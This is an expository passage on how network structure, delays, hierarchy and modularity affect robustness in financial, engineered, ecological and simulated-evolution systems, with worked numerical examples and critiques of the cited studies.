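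In financial networks, the trade-off can instead depend on the size of the shock. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi modelled banks that owe one another money. Dense links made the system more stable against small shocks but less stable against large ones.

Suppose ten banks can each absorb a loss of $10 million, and one of them fails without repaying what it owes other banks. In one arrangement, it owes the same amount to each of the other nine. In the other, the banks form two separate groups of five, and it owes money only to the four others in its group.

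| Unpaid debt | One network of ten banks | Two groups of five banks |
|---|---|---|
| $45 million | Nine banks lose $5 million each and survive | Four banks lose $11.25 million each and fail |
| $180 million | Nine banks lose $20 million each and fail | Four banks lose $45 million each and fail, but the other group survives |

Modules increase the damage from the smaller shock and reduce the damage from the larger one. Regulators choosing between the two arrangements would need to know which shocks to expect and how much worse it is to lose ten banks than five.

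These benefits depend on what passes along the links. When more creditors share a financial loss, each loses less, but a computer virus can spread to every contact without weakening.

### Highly optimized tolerance

In most of the models so far, researchers choose a structure and then test it. Carlson and Doyle instead asked what structure would result from designing a system to withstand expected disturbances. They called their theory highly optimized tolerance (HOT). *Complexity and Robustness*, a page about Carlson's research at the University of California, Santa Barbara, explains it with a toy forest on a checkerboard. Each square holds either a tree or a firebreak, and a spark that hits a tree burns every tree connected to it. Sparks are more common in some places than in others. The best designs have dense blocks of trees with thin firebreaks between them.

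A simpler version has 100 trees in a row and nine firebreaks. If the firebreaks are evenly spaced, every fire burns ten trees. Now suppose 99% of sparks land among the first 18 trees. A forester could use the firebreaks to divide those 18 trees into pairs and leave the other 82 in one block. The average loss is then 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 82, or 2.8 trees per fire. If the weather changes and sparks become equally likely everywhere, the average loss rises to 0.18 × 2 + 0.82 × 82, or 67.6 trees, while evenly spaced firebreaks would still limit each loss to ten.

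The forester's modules make the forest less fragile, as intended, but only for the expected pattern of sparks. When the pattern changes, the same design makes the forest far more fragile. Carlson and Doyle regard this "robust, yet fragile" behavior as a basic feature of highly designed and evolved systems.

The UCSB page also gives the example of airbags. They protect passengers in fast head-on collisions but can injure a small child in the front seat, even at low speed. Engineers responded by adding sensors that estimate the passenger's size, which made the car more complex. Protections like airbags can create new weaknesses, and fixing those adds more complexity.

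Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, argue that most of the complexity of organisms and advanced technology exists to provide robustness. They compare a real building with one in a computer game. The virtual building can organize the same activities with very simple walls because it doesn't need insulation, waterproofing or a load-bearing structure. They also argue that the basic shape an aircraft needs for flight is fairly simple, and that most of its complexity is in the control systems that keep it flying safely in uncertain conditions.

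If Alderson and Doyle are right that much of a system's complexity serves robustness, removing complexity from a finished system would often make it more fragile against ordinary disturbances, contrary to the usual argument that complexity causes fragility. But they support their claim with examples and do not measure how much of any system's complexity serves robustness. They also define robustness so broadly that almost any useful feature provides some kind of it. For example, they count efficiency as robustness to scarce resources and evolvability as the robustness of lineages over long periods.

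### The case against random networks

Alderson and Doyle also criticize explanations that treat designed systems as random networks. They mainly criticize a model of the Internet that Albert, Jeong and Barabási published in 2000. It represents the Internet's routers, the machines that direct data, as a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have very many links and most components have few. Such a network survives random failures well but breaks into disconnected parts when an attacker removes its hubs. Press reports called this weakness the Internet's "Achilles heel".

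According to Alderson and Doyle, the model puts the hubs in the wrong place. A router can process only a limited amount of data, so it can have a few fast links or many slow ones. Routers with many links therefore belong at the edge of the network, where they collect slow connections from individual users. Losing one of these routers would disconnect its users but leave the core working. If engineers put the hubs in the centre, as random wiring almost always does, the network would be too slow and expensive to use.

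Two networks can thus have the same number of links at each component and still respond very differently to the loss of a hub. Watts, and Buldyrev and colleagues, derived formulas that use only these link counts and the failure rule, assuming that the wiring is otherwise random. Their results describe a typical network with those link counts, whereas engineers try to design networks that are atypical.

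Models that treat a network as randomly wired can still be useful approximations. Brummitt and colleagues found that calculations from such a model agreed well with simulations on the two real power grids. Both the calculations and the simulations used the sandpile rule, so the agreement supports the simplified wiring but doesn't show that electricity follows that rule.

Alderson and Doyle point out that several different mechanisms produce power laws, so a power law in the sizes of cascades doesn't by itself identify the cause. Physicists have often taken one as a sign that a system is close to a critical value such as R = 1. The same problem weakens some of the evidence for HOT. According to the UCSB page, HOT models have successfully described the sizes of forest fires and power outages, but a good fit to those sizes cannot show that somebody optimized the system.

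### Results that depend on the failure rule

A small change to a model's rules can alter the sizes of the cascades it produces. Valdez and colleagues compare models of power grids in which a line fails when it carries too much current. In some models, only one overloaded line fails at each stage, and the computer recalculates the currents before the next failure. The sizes of the blackouts then approximately follow a power law, as those of recorded blackouts do. In other models, all the overloaded lines fail at once, and the blackouts are mostly either small or very large.

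Watts found that networks whose components had very unequal numbers of links were less vulnerable to random shocks than more uniform networks with the same average. Buldyrev and colleagues found the opposite for networks that depend on each other. A hub, which has many links, may depend on a component in the other network that has very few, so that component can easily fail and take the hub with it. And if the average number of links is fixed, more hubs mean more components with only a few links, which are the easiest to cut off.

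In *The Many Faces of Resilience*, Lewis compared a random network and a scale-free network with the same numbers of components and links. The scale-free network did better on the number of components and links whose loss would split the network, and on how much extra link capacity helped. The random network did better when he made links fail at random or attacked the largest hub. Its worst-case overload after the loss of one link was also slightly smaller, at 175% compared with 185%. The comparison shows that neither type is more robust under every test, but it covers only one pair of networks, so it can't show how often the ranking changes.

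Some conclusions follow from assumptions that many of the rules share. *Towards an Algebra for Cascade Effects* (Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar, 2015) describes a large class of models, including standard threshold models, in which failed components never recover and adding failures at the start never reduces the failures at the end. In these models, shutting down part of a network early cannot save it, whereas firefighters can stop a fire by burning a strip of forest in front of it.

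These assumptions also determine whether propagation speed can matter. Valdez and colleagues describe overload models on a flat grid in which failures spread at a nearly constant speed, which is higher when components have less spare capacity. But if nobody can intervene during the cascade, slowing it doesn't reduce the damage, so spare capacity can help only by preventing failures.

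## Models of hierarchy and of slow connections between parts

Unlike most cascade models, models of hierarchy and slow connections often include repair and recovery. The oldest and best-known of them describes how long it takes to build a complex system despite repeated interruptions.

### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon described two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus builds a watch in one piece. If he puts an unfinished watch down to answer the telephone, it falls apart. Hora joins ten parts into a subassembly that holds together by itself, then ten of these into a larger one, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. If Hora is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

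Suppose that each time a watchmaker adds a part, there is a probability p of an interruption. To complete k parts, he first has to complete k − 1 and then add one more, and he starts again if the telephone rings. The expected number of additions is therefore

Sₖ = (Sₖ₋₁ + 1)/(1 − p), which gives Sₖ = [(1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1]/p.

Hora has to build 111 assemblies of ten: 100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself. The table compares the two.

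| Chance of interruption per part | Additions by Tempus | Additions by Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.5% | 29,857 | 1,141 | 26 |
| 1% | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | 1,973 |

Simon assumed a 1% chance of interruption and estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora, twice the correct ratio. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of The Architecture of Complexity*, corrects the calculation and explains the mistake. Simon compared the work each watchmaker loses per interruption, 100 parts for Tempus and five for Hora, instead of the work per completed assembly. About nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and each of those takes ten additions rather than five, so Simon left out about half of Hora's work.

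Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. Without interruptions, he is slower, because he has to join the subassemblies as well as the parts. His advantage also depends on Tempus losing all his work at each interruption. If Tempus lost only the last ten parts, he would need about 1,120 additions at a 1% chance of interruption, slightly fewer than Hora.

Simon applied the argument to evolution by imagining parts that drift into a small space. They may drift apart again before the next part arrives, unless they have formed a stable group. He called these assumptions "not particularly realistic", though he thought they understated the advantage of hierarchy. He concluded that among complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve", and that this explains why they are so common in nature.

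The calculation alone does not establish that explanation, because hierarchies might be common for some other reason even if they are also faster to build. Saltzer gives the example of Internet names such as ginger.lcs.mit.edu. The naming system is hierarchical so that one organisation can hand over part of the naming to another without the two ever choosing the same name, and nobody has to keep reassembling it after interruptions. Researchers can test Simon's explanation more directly by simulating evolution and seeing whether hierarchy appears.

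The calculation also does not measure how fragile a finished watch is. Hora's subassemblies protect his work while he is building, but his finished watch might break just as easily as one of Tempus's if dropped.

Another of Simon's examples shows when separate parts speed up a search. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who has to guess the whole combination needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 are enough. The clicks help because the correct setting of one dial doesn't depend on the others. If turning one dial changed the correct settings of the other nine, the burglar would have to start again after every click.

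### Fast within parts, slow between them

The theory of near-decomposability is about how a finished system behaves. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, analyzed systems whose groups of components have only very weak effects on one another. As Simon later summarized the results, each group behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods it responds only to their overall state, not to the details inside them.

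Simon illustrated this with a building whose rooms have thick walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The smallest version has two rooms with two cubicles each. Heat flows between any two cubicles at a rate equal to their temperature difference multiplied by a coupling, which is 1 within a room and 0.01 between rooms. No heat escapes from the building.

A temperature difference between the two cells of a room shrinks at a rate of 1 + 1 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 2.02. A difference between the average temperatures of the rooms shrinks at a rate of 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. The relaxation time, the time a difference takes to fall to 37% of its original size, is 1 divided by the rate, so it is about 0.5 within rooms and 25 between them. The table shows what happens if one cell starts at 40° and the others at 0°.

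| Time | Heated cell | Other cell in the same room | Each cell in the other room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0° | 0.0° | 0.0° |
| 2 | 19.6° | 18.9° | 0.8° |
| 25 | 13.7° | 13.7° | 6.3° |
| 100 | 10.2° | 10.2° | 9.8° |

At time 2, one temperature reading per room is almost enough to predict the rest of the process. But the thick wall only delays the heat, and every cell still ends up at 10°, as it would with a thin wall.

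The wall makes a lasting difference if each cell also loses heat to the outside. At a loss rate of 0.1, the other room never gets warmer than 1.2°. If all the couplings were 1, so that the wall had no effect, the same two cells would reach 8.9°. Slow connections therefore reduce the harm to distant parts if the damaged part recovers before much of the disturbance has crossed.

The approximation worsens as the coupling between groups gets stronger. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) derives how its accuracy depends on the maximum coupling between groups and on properties of the groups themselves. In the four-cell building, raising the coupling between rooms from 0.01 to 0.5 gives relaxation times of 0.33 within rooms and 0.5 between them, so there is no longer a period in which each room has settled but the building has not.

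A single part with strong links to many groups can also spoil the separation. Simon considered economies nearly decomposable because most prices depend mainly on a few others, but he made an exception for consumption, which has strong links to most other parts.

### Modules defined by how disturbances spread

The modularity score Q compares numbers of links, so it does not measure how quickly a disturbance crosses them. Kolchinsky, Gates and Rocha (2015), in *Modularity and the spread of perturbations in complex dynamical systems*, defined a different score, which they call perturbation modularity. To calculate it, a researcher takes these steps:

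1. Run a model of the system from some starting state.
2. Run it again from the same state with a small change, such as a slightly higher value for one component.
3. Divide the components into groups, and calculate each group's share of the total difference between the two runs, both at the start and after a time t.
4. Repeat this for many small changes, and calculate how closely the shares at time t match those at the start, minus the match one would expect from the average shares alone.

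The best division is the one with the highest score. In the four-cell building, for a change to one randomly chosen cell, treating each room as a module gives a score of 0.5e^(−0.04t), and treating each cell as a module gives 0.25e^(−0.04t) + 0.5e^(−2.02t). Cells score higher until about t = 0.35 and rooms score higher after that, so whether something counts as a module depends on how long one waits. At t = 100 the score for rooms is only 0.01, because the heat has spread almost evenly.

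Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the method on 80 variables in eight groups of ten. Pairs of groups formed four larger groups, and pairs of those formed two larger still. The coupling was 1 within the smallest groups, 0.01 at the middle level and 0.0001 at the top. The variables changed chaotically and showed no strong correlations over 10,000 time steps, so searching for correlated variables would have missed the groups. The method recovered all three levels, each over a different range of times. After about 50 steps, disturbances had spread through the whole system and the modules disappeared.

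They also found that modules formed in systems whose wiring had none. They arranged 100 variables in a ring and coupled each one equally to its neighbours. With weak coupling, the ring gradually divided into regions that confined disturbances, although some regions took almost 7,000 steps to form. With stronger coupling and more chaotic variables, a disturbance spread round the whole ring in about 100 steps.

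A network diagram alone therefore can't show that modules contain disturbances. Perturbation modularity can also be high in a system that isn't robust, because it is calculated only from each group's share of the disturbance. A disturbance that stays in one module gets the same score whether it fades or becomes a thousand times larger.

### The time available to contain a fault

When a fault grows as it spreads, small differences in speed can matter a great deal. A fault that starts in one unit and doubles every minute reaches 1,048,576 units in 20 minutes. If it doubles every two minutes, it reaches 1,024. In general, if the fault doubles every D minutes and operators need T minutes to stop it, it reaches

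2^(T/D)

units, as long as there are enough units left to infect. If operators need 20 minutes, halving the speed of the fault reduces the damage by a factor of about 1,000. They would get the same benefit from leaving the speed alone and responding in ten minutes.

The formula depends only on the ratio of T to D. If the links that carry the fault also carry alarms and repairs, slowing them may double both times. The fault then reaches a million units in 40 minutes, and the operators gain nothing. Slowing a fault and slowing its correction have opposite effects, so a designer who wants to slow the links needs to know whether they carry faults, corrections or both.

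### Corrections that arrive late

A late correction can also become a disturbance itself. Suppose an operator adjusts a machine once a minute to cancel its error, but each reading is a minute old. The machine starts with an error of 1. The operator still sees the old error of 0 and does nothing, so the error stays at 1. From then on, each new error is the current error minus the previous one:

1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 0, −1, ...

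The machine oscillates forever. With an up-to-date reading, the operator would have removed the error in one step. If the operator corrects only a quarter of the old error each time, the errors are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31, 0.19 and so on, fading without overshooting. Correcting more than the whole old error makes the oscillations grow.

The same thing happens with continuous correction. Let x be the error, k the strength of the correction and τ the delay:

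dx/dt = −k x(t − τ).

To find when the error stops fading, one can look for a solution that oscillates at a constant size, x = cos(ωt). Its rate of change is −ω sin(ωt), and the correction is −k cos(ωt − ωτ). These are equal at all times if ω = k and ωτ = π/2, because cos(ωt − π/2) = sin(ωt). The critical delay is therefore

τ = π/(2k), or about 1.57/k.

The oscillations grow when the delay exceeds a limit, and the limit is shorter for stronger corrections. It is about 16 minutes for a correction with a strength of 0.1 per minute, and about a minute and a half for one with a strength of 1 per minute.

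A short delay can speed recovery. Yang, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Time delays modulate the stability of complex ecosystems*, found that as delays get longer, ecosystems first recover faster from disturbances and then more slowly, until they become unstable. This held for all the interaction types, connectances and numbers of species they tried. The equation for a single error gives the same pattern. Recovery is fastest when τ is about 0.37/k, where the error eventually fades 2.7 times as fast as it would without a delay. The correction responds to an earlier, larger error, so it is stronger than a correction based on the current error. When τ is longer than 0.37/k, the correction starts to overshoot.

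*Consistent role of weak and strong interactions in high- and low-diversity trophic food webs* (Gellner and McCann, 2016) reports a similar pattern when a population's growth rate varies instead of its delay. Without a delay, faster growth always speeds up recovery. With a delay, faster growth speeds up recovery only until the population begins to overshoot its equilibrium. After that, faster growth makes the population less stable.

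Delay can also change which links are harmful. In the earlier predator-prey example, with self-regulation of 1 and effects of 1.2 and −1.2, the link did not slow recovery. If all these effects, including self-regulation, have the same delay, each species alone is stable up to a delay of 1.57, but the linked pair is stable only up to 0.44. The link makes the populations oscillate, and the delay amplifies the oscillation. Yang and colleagues found that communities with a mixture of interaction types were the most stable in models with delays, whereas predator-prey communities are the most stable in models without them.

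Pigani, Sgarbossa and colleagues (2022), in *Delay effects on the stability of large ecosystems*, separated delays between species from delays in self-regulation. They started from May's random model and delayed all the effects between species by τ. They also divided self-regulation into an immediate part, d_A, and a part d_B with the same delay τ. Three cases follow:

- If σ√(SC) is at least d_A + d_B, the system is unstable whatever the delay.
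- If σ√(SC) is below d_A − d_B, the system is stable whatever the delay.
- In between, the system is stable only up to a critical delay.

When d_B is zero, the range in between disappears, and delays between species then have no effect on May's limit. In one of their examples, with 1,000 species, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, σ√(SC) is 1. The immediate self-regulation is 1.1 and the delayed part is 0.9, so May's limit is 2. The system is only halfway to that limit, but by their equations it becomes unstable when the delay exceeds about 1.3.

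Pigani and colleagues argue that delayed self-regulation is far more common than immediate self-regulation in real ecosystems. For example, a herd that overgrazes its pasture may not have fewer calves until the following year. The result is more encouraging for designers, because it suggests that slow links between components do not threaten stability as long as each component can correct itself immediately. But the model's links are random, with positive and negative effects that balance on average, so a designer would still need to check a system with a different pattern of links.

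### Links that carry both damage and recovery

In the models of delay, correction arrives late. When animals or plants move between places, a slow link can also keep out the individuals that would repair the damage. Zelnik, Arnoldi and Loreau (2019), in *The three regimes of spatial recovery*, simulated one species in a row of connected places after a sudden loss of individuals in some of them. They found three kinds of recovery:

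- Isolated: movement is slow and local growth fast, so each place recovers by itself.
- Rescue: individuals from undamaged places move in and repopulate the damaged ones.
- Mixing: movement is so fast that the loss spreads evenly before any place has recovered.

Which of these happens depends on L√(r/d), where L is the length of the landscape, r is the local growth rate and d is the rate of movement. When this value is below about 10, the loss spreads through the whole landscape. A landscape of length 100 with a growth rate of 1 therefore reaches the mixing regime when d is about 100.

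Barriers between places do the most harm when damage is severe but local. If a disturbance kills every individual in 40% of the landscape, the empty places can't recover without migrants. A disturbance that kills 40% of the individuals in every place causes the same total loss, but Zelnik and colleagues found that the landscape recovered from it much faster. The best speed of movement thus depends on whether the damaged places can recover alone.

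Long-distance movement can remove the protection that distance provides. Rauch and Bar-Yam (2006), in *Long-range interactions and evolutionary stability in a predator-prey system*, studied a model that also applies to pathogens and hosts. When pathogens spread only to nearby hosts, the most aggressive strains exhaust the hosts around them and die out, while hosts elsewhere survive. With enough long-distance spread, aggressive strains reach new hosts before exhausting the nearby ones, and the whole population can go extinct. The change from survival to extinction is sudden, so a system might gain many long-distance links without apparent harm before a few more destroy it.

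Movement can even destabilize a system that would be stable in any single place. Baron and Galla (2020), in *Dispersal-induced instability in complex ecosystems*, added movement to a version of May's model with predators and prey. They used an idea from Alan Turing, who had shown that diffusion can make a stable chemical mixture unstable. A small example shows how this works. Take two identical patches, and let x be the difference between them in the number of prey and y the difference in the number of predators. Suppose that, without movement,

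dx/dt = x − 2y and dy/dt = 2x − 2y.

A patch with extra prey soon has extra predators, which eat the surplus, and the difference fades. If predators move between the patches at a rate m, this subtracts 2my from the second equation. The difference then grows when m is greater than 1, because predators leave the patch with extra prey too quickly to control their numbers.

In Baron and Galla's model, movement never stabilized an unstable system. In more complex communities, a smaller difference between the speeds of predators and prey was enough to cause instability. When Baron and Galla simulated 100 species with more realistic population growth, the populations settled down without movement but fluctuated erratically with it.

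Other models give the opposite result. Baron and Galla cite work by Gravel and colleagues in which movement stabilized ecosystems. They suggest the results differ because individuals in that model could move from any patch to any other with equal probability. *Mutualism and Dispersal Heterogeneity Shape Stability, Biodiversity, and Structure of Theoretical Plant–Pollinator Meta-Networks* (Onyeagoziri, Minoarivelo and Hui, 2025) reports that faster movement made groups of plant and pollinator communities more stable, until the effect leveled off. When a species became too numerous in one place, more individuals left, which strengthened its self-regulation.

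These results show that slow movement is not always safer. Movement tends to help when it removes a surplus or brings in replacements, and to harm when it spreads damage or carries away whatever was controlling the damage. The models can show that each effect is possible, but experiments with migration between living populations are better evidence of which one dominates in practice.

### Fast and slow layers of control

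A system may need corrections that are both fast and well judged, but a mechanism that is good at one is often bad at the other. Doyle, who helped develop the theory of highly optimized tolerance, has also studied how layers of control can deal with this problem. *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed–accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control* (Nakahira, Doyle and colleagues, 2021) examines the problem in people riding a simulated mountain bike.

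A rider has to absorb sudden bumps and follow the turns of the trail. Bumps come without warning and call for a quick reflex, which can be crude. The rider can see the turns in advance and has time for slower, more accurate planning. In the experiment, people steered along a trail on a screen while a motor pushed the wheel to imitate bumps. Their error with bumps and turns together was about the sum of their errors with each alone, which suggests that the reflex and planning layers worked without much interference.

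The researchers relate this division of labour to the structure of nerves. A nerve of a given thickness can contain a few thick fibres, which carry signals quickly, or many thin ones, which are slower but can carry more information. A body with only one kind would have to give up speed or accuracy, while a body with both can respond quickly to bumps and still follow the trail closely.

The same arrangement can limit a fault that grows. A fuse is fast and rigid, cutting the current whenever it is too high, whatever the cause, while a slower, more flexible engineer can find out what went wrong and decide how to restore power. If a fault starts at one unit and doubles every minute, an automatic switch that isolates it after two minutes stops it at four units. The engineer can then take 20 minutes over the repair, in which time the fault would otherwise have grown past a million units.

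The rigid layer sometimes acts when it should not. For example, a switch that disconnects a healthy generator during a power shortage makes the shortage worse, and the engineer may be too slow to stop the next switch from doing the same. Fast layers are therefore safest when their actions are small, local and easy to reverse.

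## Simulated evolution: what makes modules and hierarchy appear

Simon argued that hierarchies are common because a system made of stable parts is quicker to build. Biologists have proposed many other reasons for modules and hierarchies. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides the explanations for modules into two classes. In the first, modules spread because they give an advantage, such as stability, robustness or evolvability, which is how quickly a lineage adapts to a new task or environment. In the second, they are a side effect of another process, such as the accidental copying of genes. Only explanations based on stability or robustness support the claim that modules arise because they lower fragility, since a lineage can adapt quickly even if each of its members breaks easily.

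Nobody can watch modules evolve over millions of years, so researchers evolve small networks in a computer:

1. Generate a population of random networks.
2. Give every network a task and score its answers.
3. Copy the best networks, with small random changes such as an added or removed link.
4. Repeat for thousands of generations, then measure modularity.

Researchers then change one condition, such as what the score rewards, and check whether modules appear.

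### Goals that change but share subgoals

In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved modular networks by repeatedly changing the task. One of their tasks used an artificial retina with eight pixels, four on each side. Certain patterns on each side counted as objects. In one version, the network had to report whether there was an object on both sides (the AND task). In another, it had to report whether there was an object on at least one side (the OR task).

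Both goals require the same two subtasks, recognizing objects on the left and on the right, and differ only in how the network combines the answers. Kashtan and Alon called such goals modularly varying. When they switched between the goals, the networks evolved a module for each side. Under a fixed goal, evolution produced networks without clear modules, and networks that had evolved modules lost them once the goals stopped changing.

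An example with two links shows why. Suppose a component receives inputs x and y and outputs ax + by, where a and b are the strengths of the links. The first goal is an output of 1 when both inputs are 1, so a + b must equal 1. The second is an output of 1 when x is 1 and y is −1, so a − b must equal 1. Under the first goal alone, a = b = 0.5 works as well as a = 1 and b = 0. Only a = 1 and b = 0 satisfies both goals, and b = 0 means there is no link from y.

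A component with a = b = 0.5 fails when the goal changes. The smallest adjustment that meets the second goal sets a = 1 and b = 0, and the component then needs no further adjustment however often the goals alternate. But if the first goal becomes permanent, a mutation that lowers a and raises b by the same amount does no harm. The component can then drift away from the modular solution, because only the changing goals were keeping it there.

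In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) developed a model of modularly varying goals simple enough to solve mathematically. They used it to explain why evolution in the simulations can be much faster under such goals than under a constant goal.

Changing goals do not always produce modules. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a simulation of hosts and parasites in which the target pattern of gene activity kept alternating. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half the genes took part in the contest.

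The way genes move between individuals may also matter. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals* (2007), modules appeared when the environment changed and individuals could acquire genes from others in the population, as bacteria do. One plausible reason is that a group of genes is more useful to a recipient if it works without the rest of the donor's network. The model fixed the number of links at 346, so the modules came from rearranging links.

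### A cost for every link

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, questioned how far changing goals can explain modularity in nature. Nobody knows how many natural environments change while keeping the same subproblems, or whether they do so often enough to produce modules. Clune and his colleagues tested an older idea from neuroscience, that modules are a side effect of keeping connections few and short. A nerve fibre takes material to build and energy to run, and a longer fibre delays the signal more.

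They kept the retina task fixed at AND and compared two rules for reproduction. The first counted only the share of correct answers, while the second also counted connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all the links. Under the second rule, the program ignored connection cost in three-quarters of its comparisons between networks. In the rest, a network won only if it was at least as good on both measures and better on one.

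They ran each version 50 times for 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks in each generation, and examined the best network from every run. To test how quickly networks adapted to a new task, they collected 50 networks of each kind that performed the first task perfectly, moved each one to the other task 50 times, and counted the generations until it performed perfectly again. The figures in the table are medians, except for the percentages of runs.

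| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

The cost produced modules without any change in the environment. Modularity roughly matched the highest level that changing goals produced, and combining the two raised it further. The networks with a cost also performed better, perhaps because they had fewer links and so fewer values to get right.

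To find out why networks with low connection costs are modular, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks with perfect scores existed at almost every combination, so selection for performance alone does not favor modular networks. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were all modular. Much of this is due to the task, which requires a network to combine the pixels on the left with one another, and likewise those on the right, but to bring the two sides together only once, at the end. Most links between the sides are therefore unnecessary, and selection for low connection cost removes them.

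When Clune and colleagues generated networks at random, without any task, those with low connection costs also tended to be modular. Networks with few links, such as trees, can have a high Q whatever they do. A connection cost also raised modularity on a task without separate subtasks, in which the network had to report whether any four of the eight pixels were on, although modularity was lower than on the original task. Some of the rise in Q from 0.18 to 0.42 may therefore reflect sparser wiring rather than useful modules. The separation of left and right inputs in 56% of runs is stronger evidence of useful modules, because it matches the subtasks.

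Several checks support the conclusion that the cost was responsible:

- Replacing the cost with a random number, which the program also tried to optimize, did not have the same effect.
- Counting links instead of measuring their length gave similar results.
- Shuffling the positions of the inputs still gave a Q of 0.35, so the modules did not depend on the left and right pixels being in separate places.
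- Making mutations remove links ten times as often as they added them neither reduced the number of links nor produced modules. The networks needed selection against costly links, not just frequent losses.

Another group later found that a connection cost also produced modules when they optimized the architecture of computer chips.

The adaptation results are harder to generalize. A network that already has a detector for each side can change from AND to OR by adjusting one threshold, the level of input at which a component switches on, so adapting in only three generations is unsurprising. The test shows that modules help when a new problem recombines old subproblems, but not that they help with an entirely new one.

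*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* presents this work as a challenge to the view that selective forces alone produce modularity. This is slightly misleading, because a connection cost is itself a selective force. The experiment shows that selection can produce modules without favouring them for anything they do.

### Hierarchy from the same cost

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, used the same method to study hierarchy. Their main task has three levels. The network receives eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct answer follows from these steps:

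1. Divide the inputs into four pairs, and check whether both inputs in each pair are 1.
2. Divide the four results into two pairs, and check whether exactly one result in each pair is positive.
3. Answer yes if both of these checks are positive.

A network can solve the problem without following the intermediate steps. Networks that evolved for performance alone tended to combine all the inputs at once. Networks that evolved with a connection cost were more hierarchical and more modular, and contained components that computed more of these steps. They also evolved a solution in fewer generations and adapted faster to other tasks that shared some of the steps.

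Hierarchy and modularity rose together, so Mengistu and colleagues tested whether hierarchy was a by-product of modularity. They ran a third version of the simulation that rewarded high performance, low connection cost and low modularity. The resulting networks were no more modular than those that evolved for performance alone, but they were significantly more hierarchical and adapted faster. A connection cost can therefore produce hierarchy even when selection acts against modularity.

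This control also makes it unclear what the hierarchy score measures. Mengistu and colleagues use "hierarchy" to mean nested hierarchy, which a network with low modularity can hardly have. The score must therefore partly reflect some other arrangement, perhaps many inputs converging step by step on a single output. This makes the experiment weaker evidence for nested modules than for hierarchy in a broader sense.

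It also doesn't separate the effect of hierarchy from that of sparseness. Networks with a connection cost have fewer links, so mutations have fewer values to adjust, which could speed up adaptation even without modules or hierarchy. Mengistu and colleagues acknowledge that sparseness might explain some or even all of the gain. A better test would compare hierarchical and non-hierarchical networks with the same number of links.

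### Fewer links without modules

A recent experiment shows that a network's connection cost can fall a lot without the network becoming modular, although the experiment's author interprets the results differently. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Dehghani (2026) evolved reservoirs to predict a chaotic pattern that changes in space and time. A reservoir is a network whose random internal links stay fixed while training adjusts only the final step, which turns the network's activity into an answer. The score rewarded accurate predictions but included neither modularity nor connection cost.

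Over about 50 generations of 300 reservoirs each, the typical prediction error fell roughly tenfold. Average connection cost fell from about 68 to 29, and half of that drop came in the first six or seven generations. Modularity stayed close to 0.44. Dehghani interprets this as a balance between separation and integration that selection maintained because prediction required it.

However, 0.44 is a rescaled value of Q, because Dehghani set the lowest modularity in the population to 0 and the highest to 1. The original values ranged from −0.028 to 0.036, so the band corresponds to a Q of about zero, meaning that these networks are no more modular than expected by chance. A whole network counted as one module also has a Q of zero, so the sharp peak may come from reservoirs in which the program found no modules.

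Selection also had little opportunity to create modules. Five settings evolved, such as the size of the reservoir and the number of links per component, but the computer drew new random links for every reservoir. Selection could therefore change the number of links but could not preserve particular ones. Average modularity stayed close to zero from the first generations and had almost no correlation with prediction error. The simplest explanation for the low modularity is the random wiring.

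In the retina experiments, by contrast, mutations could remove a particular link between the two sides. This difference suggests that pressure to use fewer links produces useful modules only if evolution can keep the necessary links and remove the rest.

### Modules from copying and distance

Modules can also appear without any selection for performance or economy. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, the copy at first interacts with the same partners as the original. Suppose gene A interacts with B and C. After A is duplicated, B and C each interact with both copies, so the network has four links among four genes instead of two among three. The new links are all in A's neighbourhood of the network. Mutations later remove some links and add others.

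Solé and Fernández, in *Modularity "for free" in genome architecture?*, modelled repeated copying and change of this kind. Modular, hierarchical networks appeared as a by-product when there were just enough links to join separate fragments into a connected whole. Solé and Fernández suggest that selection may still have had an indirect role, by adjusting the average number of links until networks were in this sparse range.

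*The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* cites evidence against this explanation for the bacterium *E. coli*. A study of how the network that switches its genes on and off evolved found that the network had grown through gene transfer from other organisms rather than through duplication. Duplication might still explain modules elsewhere, such as in the protein interactions of yeast, which are structured like the networks that some duplication models produce.

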